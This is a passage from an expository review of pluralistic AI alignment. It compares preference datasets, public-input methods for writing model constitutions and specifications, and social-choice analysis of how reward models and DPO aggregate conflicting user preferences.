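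The same reservation may apply to persona summaries. Letting users correct them might help, but the survey didn't test that. The 530 participants had also twice agreed to tell researchers their preferences, so they may like being asked more than most people do.

### Choosing from what is on offer

When researchers ask people to choose between answers rather than describe what they want, the result depends on which answers they show. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they are struggling with a loss. A religious person may want comfort that draws on their faith, while someone else may want to hear that healing takes time. If all the answers shown are secular, the religious person still has to pick one, and the researchers will record a preference for a secular answer.

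*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, measured how often this is likely to happen. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them, in a language of their country, and chose one of four answers to each.

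Most of the prompts tested one of two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Two of the four candidate answers leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, the third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing the traditional or survival answer scored 0, the balanced answer 0.5, and the secular-rational or self-expression answer 1. A person's position on a dimension was their average score.

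The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place their answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They matched only 41% of people's scores.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that figure by taking the models' lowest score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at or above both. It is the share of people whose values fall within or beyond the models' range. It doesn't measure how many people like the models' answers, and the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. The result also depends on language. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

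### Making the candidates differ

Developers usually produce candidate answers by having one or more models answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in word choice controlled by a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature changes the wording, but Zhang and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably produce answers with different values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer.

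Suppose 1,000 people each make one choice about grief, and half of them want a traditional answer. If 15% of the sets include one, only 75 of those 500 people can choose it, and a raw count would put support for traditional answers at 7.5%. An analyst could get the correct figure of 50% by counting only the 150 sets that offered both kinds of answer, but the other 850 choices would provide no information about faith. Recruiting more people would not change these proportions.

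To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Because the model writes them together, it can make each one different. They call this negatively correlated sampling, meaning that an answer of one type makes another of that type less likely in the same set. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 choices would now be informative.

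To test whether this helps with training, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: ordinary answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from the same Llama model. They used GPT-4o in place of people to pick the answer that better fitted a given value, then trained two Llama models with several methods, including SFT and DPO. Models trained on either of the first two sets gave answers that fitted the value better than the original models' answers only about half the time, compared with about 70% to 90% of the time for models trained on the deliberately different answers.

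GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that varied candidates make a value easier to learn, but not that people who hold the value would like the trained model. The remedy also covers only the kinds of difference the model is told to produce. A model told to represent diverse values might still write four packing lists of forty items each, so a developer interested in length would have to ask for lists of different lengths.

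Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 hired annotators in the same five countries. The annotators were separate from the 15,000 survey participants and less representative. For the first message in each conversation, the annotators saw three deliberately different answers and one ordinary one. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and the annotators explained 44% of their choices. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives developers more data for training for individuals. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree, which Ouyang and colleagues' data rarely showed.

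### Preferences written from a values survey

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue in *PLURAL* that both datasets cover too few kinds of people. They say PRISM relies heavily on the United States and the United Kingdom, and Community Alignment covers only three non-Western countries. Community Alignment's list actually has at most two, Brazil and India. They also argue that both datasets record which assistant answers people like without isolating the values behind those choices.

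Agarwal and colleagues' alternative starts from the Integrated Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022. They sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave and dropped those about how respondents see the world or live their own lives. For each person and group of questions, a language model received the person's background and answers and wrote five situations in which a user asks for advice. Each situation came with one response that fitted the person's answers and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, all in English.

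None of the survey respondents saw an assistant's answer. If someone told an interviewer that family matters more to them than work, a language model inferred what that person would want an assistant to tell someone offered overtime. People can hold a value without wanting an assistant to recommend it to others. In the PRISM statements, 265 people objected to an assistant that pushes opinions or shows bias.

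The team used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each version on 900 dilemmas and compared its answers with a cultural profile of the country from GLOBE, an earlier study of middle managers. Training reduced the average distance from the profile by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Simply telling the model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%.

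People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared the answers, choosing the one more typical of values in their country. They picked the trained model's answer over the original's about 66% of the time overall, although the result for Brazil alone, 58%, could be due to chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the figures were 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. These choices may not reflect what evaluators wanted, since someone could recognise an answer as typically Indian without wanting it. The team selected the 36 prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the advantage may also be smaller in ordinary use.

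Training lost most of the differences between countries. The five DPO models preserved about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, and SFT preserved about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a model that assumes a user holds the average values of their country may stereotype them.

### Differences between countries and within them

How serious that risk is depends on how much people in the same country differ. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a respondent came from, using only their survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Many small differences between countries can add up to a reliable guess, so this accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that nationality matters more than individual differences.

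If two countries' average answers differed by half a standard deviation on each of 41 unrelated questions, only about 6% of the variation on any one question would be between the countries. The rest would be among people within them. Yet a program that used all 41 answers could identify a person's country about 19 times out of 20. So a high score on this test is compatible with much larger differences within countries than between them.

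Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of such differences. In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answers, with a substantial share of people at each end of both dimensions. Some of that spread may be chance, because each person's score rests on few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven for each if the team split them evenly. If everyone had picked at random among the three prepared answers, about a quarter of people would still have scored above 0.7 or below 0.3. People in the same country chose differently from one another, but finding out how much of this reflects lasting values would require testing the same people again.

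PRISM provides similar evidence, which is also somewhat noisy. In the American sample, the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, against at most three others. One model ranked seven places lower among people born in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those born in Africa. But PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

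The written statements show regional differences too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that participants from Latin America were about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and that those from German-speaking and neighbouring countries were 21 points more likely to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty. Only 18% of all participants asked for caution, so even with 21 points added, most people in that region didn't mention it. Men were about 12 points less likely than others to ask for friendliness. The researchers had no prior hypothesis and describe these results as exploratory.

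Language makes countries even harder to compare. PRISM participants wrote in English wherever they lived, and 41% were not native speakers. Zhang and colleagues' survey was in a different language for most countries, so a difference between Italy and Brazil could come partly from the translation.

The evidence suggests that people differ more within countries than between them, but none of the three teams reports in its main results how much more. The spread within each country is reason enough for a developer not to infer a personal setting from a user's location. In all five countries, some people chose the traditional answers and others chose the secular ones, so a single setting for Italy, for example, would suit only some of the people there.

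## Writing a behaviour specification from what people say and choose

People may write thousands of sentences about how an assistant should behave, or make thousands of choices between answers, but a behaviour specification has to be short enough to read and apply. Since 2023, research teams have tried several ways of condensing these responses into a specification. Researchers or language models make many of the decisions in that process, so it isn't obvious how much of the finished text comes from the people they consulted.

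### Letting people vote on each other's rules

The most direct method is to have the public write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this with 1,002 American adults. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

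Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

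Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The team then ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group votes "agree". The formula prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. If 85% of each group agrees with one statement, its score is 0.72. If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a second statement, its score is 0.57. If group A has four times as many members as group B, 88% of all participants agree with the second statement, and an ordinary count would rank it above the first.

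To decide how many statements to keep, the team counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and found 95. They then added public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement therefore needed at least 72% support in each group, even if everyone in the other group agreed with it. "Pass" votes counted against a statement because only agreement raised the score. The cut-off made the two constitutions comparable, but it wasn't based on how much support a rule ought to have. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, statements with less support would have been included.

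The rule also leaves out the subjects people disagree on most. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of two conflicting statements from the exercise. One said AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and the other said developers should not train AI on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). When each group rejects the other's statement, neither gets in, and the model's behaviour on that subject depends on the rest of its training.

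Huang and colleagues found little polarisation overall. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points, as they would if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. They take this as a sign of common ground, but it may partly reflect how general the statements were. Few people would vote against "AI should be respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Most participants might well support both thorough and concise answers, but their votes wouldn't show how long a packing list should be.

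Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging gave each idea the same weight, however many people had raised it.

### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping all other data and settings the same. The method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the constitution's principles and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers to new prompts, and a language model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These picks replace human labels in reinforcement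 learning.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The trained models performed much alike on general tests:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
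| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 | 22 |

The Elo points come from human raters who chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and this lead was only just statistically significant. (The paper's table labels that row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

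The clearest difference was on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. That fits the emphasis of its constitution. However, the team trained only one model on each constitution, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

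The models also handled controversial questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model was more likely to decline to give an opinion. Probably for that reason, its answers to opinion polls were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning, from very liberal to very conservative, by two or three percentage points. People who want an impartial assistant want one that doesn't share their opinions, so comparing its poll answers with theirs is a poor test of whether a model does what the public wants.

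Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. They recruited separate raters for the comparisons and do not describe any vote by the original participants on the finished constitution or the model.

### Inferring rules from choices

Many developers already have large collections of preference pairs but no written account of what the people who labelled them wanted. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to work backwards from the labels to a constitution. They look for the list c, of at most n principles, that makes a language model's choices match the original ones as often as possible:

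best list = the c that maximises agreement(human choices, model's choices using c), with |c| ≤ n

Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair and its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, choosing the first answer, the second or "not relevant".
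5. The software drops principles that don't help to predict the labels and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones.

Findeis and colleagues first tested this on invented data based on known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the original rules. They then used human choices from AlpacaEval, with 65 pairs for writing the constitution and another 65 for testing it. GPT-4o could already predict most of these choices without a constitution, so adding one made little difference.

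For a harder test, the team reversed every label. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one written from the reversed data. On a larger sample, the constitution raised agreement from 34% to 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels with the same constitutions. The method can therefore capture preferences that differ from those a model learned in training, at least when the model is capable enough.

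Findeis and colleagues also wrote personal constitutions for two visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. One had made nine choices and the other twelve. Each constitution had three principles and improved predictions for its own user but not for the other. However, the team tested the constitutions on the same choices they had used to write them, so the result doesn't show that the constitutions would predict either person's later choices. If they could, a personal constitution could serve the same purpose as a persona summary.

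### Several explanations for the same choice

Labels show which answer people chose, but not why. Suppose someone chooses between two packing lists three times, and each time picks the shorter one, which is also the one without headings. "Prefer short lists" and "Prefer lists without headings" both predict all three choices. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which preference the person has. That would take a choice between a short list with headings and a long one without.

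Real datasets contain the same problem. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle that favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched about 57% of human choices in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Presumably few people want overly long answers, so users may have chosen longer ones because those contained more of what they needed. A developer who copied the principle into a specification would be asking for unnecessary length as well as useful content.

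Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions can explain the same labels equally well, and that their method can't show which principles people used. They are especially concerned about explanations of how demographic groups differ. Someone looking for a stereotype could pick whichever explanation suited it. From 30 choices by PRISM participants born in one region, the method inferred that they liked concise answers. From 80 choices by participants born in another, it often inferred that they liked detail. Each constitution helped predict its own group's choices but predicted the other group's poorly. Again, the team did not test either constitution on new choices from the same group.

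In a more recent method, *Democratic ICAI*, simulated people debate the reasons for each choice, which produces a wider range of explanations. But their debate can't establish which reason the real person had.

### Why a list of principles doesn't settle a choice

Even if every principle is right, someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a constitution favours answers that cover everything the user might need, are easy to act on and are short. If a model judges a forty-item packing list better on the first two principles and a fifteen-item list better on the third, a majority vote across the principles selects the long list, while giving priority to brevity selects the short one. An LLM judge given the whole constitution will combine the principles in its own way, which nobody has written down.

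Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this affects the outcome. They inferred constitutions from three datasets, including PRISM, using six sets of models. An LLM judge and a simple majority vote, using the same principles, chose the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Which answer a principle favours also depends on the model interpreting it. When two models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. Repeated runs of the same model agreed about 80% of the time, so the disagreement between models was partly noise and partly a difference in how they interpreted the principle.

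Better wording helped a little. Clifford and colleagues dropped weak principles early and had a model rewrite borderline ones after seeing cases where they had worked and failed. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| LLM judge matches the human choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches the human choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |

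The refined principles made the simple vote nearly as accurate as the judge, which suggests that the judge had been compensating for vague wording. Both still got about a third of the human choices wrong. No short list could predict every choice, because people disagree, but a developer still shouldn't treat such a constitution as a full account of what people want.

This problem also arises when the public, rather than a model, supplies the principles. Huang and colleagues included each public statement independently and left the trade-offs between them to the model. The voters therefore helped choose the principles but had no say in which one takes priority when two conflict.

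### Adding people's reasons

Asking people why they made a choice can help narrow down the explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks them to rephrase this in English, and a longer one asks what the two nonsense words mean. The annotators preferred the longer answer, and their comments were about tone. They found the request to use English a little snarky and dismissive. From their choice alone, a model might infer that people like detail.

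People's explanations may not capture everything that influenced a choice, but they provide evidence that the label alone lacks. They are also limited to what came up in the conversations. Using a keyword count, Bell and colleagues found that 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations mentioned fairness and 2.5% mentioned safety. Of the more general PRISM statements, 11.5% mentioned fairness and 10.7% mentioned safety.

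Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore draws on both sources:

| Step | Reasons from HelpSteer2 | Statements from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A language model turns each explanation into one or more general principles | A language model splits each statement into separate principles |
| Clustering | Software groups principles that are similar enough | Software groups principles so that views held by different sets of people keep their place |
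| Summarising | A language model condenses the five most central principles in each group into one | The same |
| Scoring | How well the principle predicts the annotators' choices | How similar the principles in the group are to one another |

The five best principles from each source make up the constitution. For the HelpSteer2 principles, the score is:

score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

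The extra nine in the denominator prevents a principle from winning on the basis of only a handful of correct cases. A principle that is right in nine out of ten relevant pairs scores 0.47, while one that is right in 700 out of 1,000 scores 0.69.

The PRISM statements don't refer to particular answers, so there are no choices to predict. Bell and colleagues use the similarity of the principles within a group as a rough stand-in for consensus, but this doesn't measure how many people support them. Three people who wrote almost the same sentence could outrank 300 who expressed a shared wish in many different ways.

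### Judging a whole constitution or one principle

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people two constitutions of ten principles each, one from their method and one from the inverse method. Participants said which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI in the United States, then rated both on three qualities. The table shows how many participants favoured each constitution.

| Question | Grounded | Inverse | Tie |
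|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to people with different views | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Participants clearly preferred the grounded constitution, but its advantage on the last two qualities is smaller than Bell and colleagues' win rates of 74% and 71% suggest. Those rates leave out ties, and only about half of all participants rated the grounded constitution higher on each quality.

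The difference almost disappeared when another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the full lists. On a five-point scale, the average rating for personal use was 4.57 for the inverse method's principles and 4.44 for the grounded ones. The inverse method's principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, but only the difference on fairness was statistically significant.

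Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation may be that almost any sensible principle sounds good in isolation, and people notice what is missing only when they compare complete lists. Most of the inverse constitution concerned clear, detailed and helpful answers, and it did not mention truthfulness or harm. The grounded constitution covered accuracy, harmful information, impartiality and kindness. Across the two preference questions, all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who had chosen the grounded constitution.

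These topics were much more common in the PRISM statements, which the inverse method never received. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the grounded constitution's advantage came from people's reasons and how much from the addition of PRISM. To find out, researchers would have to leave out PRISM and compare a constitution based on the HelpSteer2 choices alone with one based on the same choices plus the annotators' reasons.

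The team trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on each constitution. The two versions scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the other's. The extra source may also explain this difference, since only the grounded model's constitution has a principle against harmful information.

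Neither constitution would help the user who wanted a shorter packing list, because none of the twenty principles calls for brevity. Several of the inverse method's principles call for detail, and one of the grounded ones calls for "clear, detailed, and step-by-step instructions". Many PRISM statements also include "unless the user asks" conditions, which show what a user should be able to change, but none of the principles keeps them.

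The difference between the two surveys is also relevant to Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants voted on one statement at a time. High agreement on each statement doesn't show that they would have chosen the finished constitution over Anthropic's.

Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify. They caution that their scores are not votes, because the people who supplied the reasons and statements never saw the resulting principles. The survey doesn't show whether those people would approve the principles, because the team recruited survey participants separately and asked them to choose between two texts, not to approve one.

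### Comparing people's rankings with an existing specification

OpenAI already had a specification, so it looked for where the public disagreed with it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company said in February 2025 that early findings had led to some changes. In August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), a fuller account of a later exercise.

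For this exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for judging the answers. OpenAI had generated three to reflect different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. This gave participants a more meaningful choice than four versions of the same answer, but OpenAI still decided which subjects and opinions they saw.

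OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read. OpenAI calls this system the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

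If the 80% refers to pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker might have agreed with participants nearly as often without reading the Spec. Running it without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one, would show how much the Spec contributed.

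OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways, one of them automated. In that version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under each draft, and OpenAI selected the drafts that brought the new rankings closer to people's. The reasoning model proposed many of the same edits whether OpenAI gave it large batches of conversations or one conversation at a time. An edit that passes this test changes how one model applies the Spec, but another model might interpret the new wording differently, as Clifford and colleagues found with other principles.

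In the human-led version, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or didn't address each edit. This approach picked up nuance better than the automated version. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed. But a researcher can't read every response if there are many more participants.

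### Which edits OpenAI accepted

Reviewers at OpenAI then weighed the proposals against safety policy, changes already under way and risks that a participant couldn't see in a single conversation. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news item from a company that sells access to AI models, names three of the outcomes:

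| Subject | What participants supported | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Clearer permission | Adopted as a clarification |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Fewer restrictions | Rejected because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Postponed for further research and product work |

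OpenAI adopted the edit on this list that made existing rules clearer and rejected the two that would have loosened restrictions. A reasonable argument for rejecting them is that someone ranking four answers to one prompt isn't considering what happens if a campaign generates a million personalised messages. OpenAI points out that participants judged behaviours in isolation, for example without weighing erotica against children's safety. But it could have put those trade-offs to participants and asked again. Instead, it made the final decision using considerations that participants had no chance to discuss.

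It is unclear whether OpenAI kept the clarification on political content when it reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the clarification may well have remained. But Newsroom America reports that the revision adjusted some defaults, and the two documents could be similar overall even if one sentence was dropped. Participants in the 2025 exercise would have to compare the texts themselves to find out what happened to their suggestions.

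In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company was still investing in.

### Who proposes, decides and approves

The procedures differ mainly in how far the public's role extends beyond supplying data.

| Procedure | What people supply | Who drafts the rules | What decides which rules stay | Did the contributors approve the final text? |
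|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes | Participants, with rewording by researchers | The votes, with a cut-off chosen by researchers | No, only individual statements |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Choices between answers | A language model | How well a rule predicts the choices | No |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | Choices, reasons and general statements | A language model | Predictions for one half, similarity for the other | No |
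| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings, reasons and criteria | A language model or a researcher | OpenAI's internal review | No |

Collective Constitutional AI gave participants the most control, because they could both propose rules and vote on them. But it produced an experimental model, whereas OpenAI's exercise contributed to the specification for a widely used product. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public suggestions about rules with higher authority, so the public has more influence over defaults than over fixed limits.

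OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants and may have misread what they wanted. It says that to be sure, it would have to ask people directly about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. Bell and colleagues found that people rated nearly every principle highly on its own, which suggests that asking them to approve edits one at a time would not be enough. A better test would show the original participants the old and new specifications together, along with answers from a model trained on each. Someone who likes both "be thorough" and "be concise" could then compare two packing lists and choose the version they want.

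Even if a constitution clearly won a vote, some people would get one they didn't choose. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, ten of the 51 participants personally preferred the inverse method's constitution. Participants gave 20 explanations for choosing it across the questions about personal use and governing AI, and half of these were that it would lead to more direct answers. A developer could offer more direct answers as a personal setting and keep the other constitution as the default.

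## What theory says about combining conflicting expectations

Pooled training settles disagreements between users by a fixed rule that follows from the training formulas, even if the developer never chose one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, helps identify that rule and compare it with others.

### How a 70% majority gets its way almost every time

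Suppose 70% of users prefer a short packing list, S, and 30% prefer a roomy one, R. Given enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores S higher than R by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap still reflects the disagreement correctly, since it corresponds to a 70% chance that a random user prefers S.

The next step removes most of the disagreement. By the formula in the first section, the best assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β). If the assistant starts out equally likely to write either list, then after training:

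odds of S = exp(0.85/β) = (7/3)^(1/β)

The table applies the same formula to majorities of different sizes and shows how often the assistant writes S.

| Users who prefer S | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

With β at 1, the assistant would reproduce the split among users. But *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as a common default for DPO, and at that value the 30% almost never get the list they want. Even an assistant that wrote S only 1% of the time before training would write it 98% of the time afterwards.

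The calculation assumes that training reaches the best possible result for these two answers, but a short training run may stop well before that. Experiments still show the same tendency. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used film-review data in which a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. A model trained with a single reward wrote very positive sentences and ignored conciseness. Some developers make the problem worse by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the packing-list example, that would remove the 30% from the data altogether.

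### How an unpopular answer can change the winner

With three answers, the majority's favourite may not get the highest score. For example, suppose A is a fifteen-item list, B a forty-item list and C a hundred-item list. 55% of users rank them A, B, C, and the other 45%, who want to be thorough, rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
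|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give each response and β is 0.1, after training it would write the forty-item list 99.5% of the time. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A wins by 55 to 45, even though nobody's preferences have changed and C was nobody's first choice.

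The reason is that a single score per answer can't fit all three comparisons. Everyone prefers B to C, so B's score has to be far above C's, and the best overall fit then puts B above A as well. The fitted scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. If every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the data are unlimited and the reward model can give any answer any score, then the scores rank answers by their average win rate. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by place in each voter's ranking.

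Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which some answers come up more often than others. In the packing-list example, B beats A whenever C makes up more than a tenth of the candidate responses. A developer whose model tends to write very long lists could therefore end up with a longer default solely because of the mix of candidates. Zhang and colleagues' survey raised a related problem: people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. Here everyone can choose their favourite, but the other candidates still affect the outcome.

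B could be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and mention the usual criticism that this rewards blandness. A developer might well want a compromise as the default, but a compromise is harder to defend when it depends on how many hundred-item lists the model happened to write.

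People can also manipulate the Borda count. If A's supporters had pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would have been 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would have won. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users who know that their feedback trains the assistant might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on data labelled partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when each kind of label was used separately, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method can therefore detect that a dataset combines different standards, but it doesn't show who holds which standard or what the assistant should do about it.

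### Choosing a voting rule deliberately

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should openly choose the rule for combining conflicting feedback. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same answers, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and the rule combines these predictions. This would reduce the influence of heavy users, because the developer decides who is in the sample.

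The choice of rule matters a great deal. In an example from the paper, 23 people rank three answers, here called X, Y and Z. Four people rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | Z, Y, X (25, 24 and 20 points) |
| Instant runoff | Drops the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | X, Y, Z |
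| Ranked pairs | Follows the majority on each pair, ignoring the narrowest majority if they form a circle | Y, Z, X |

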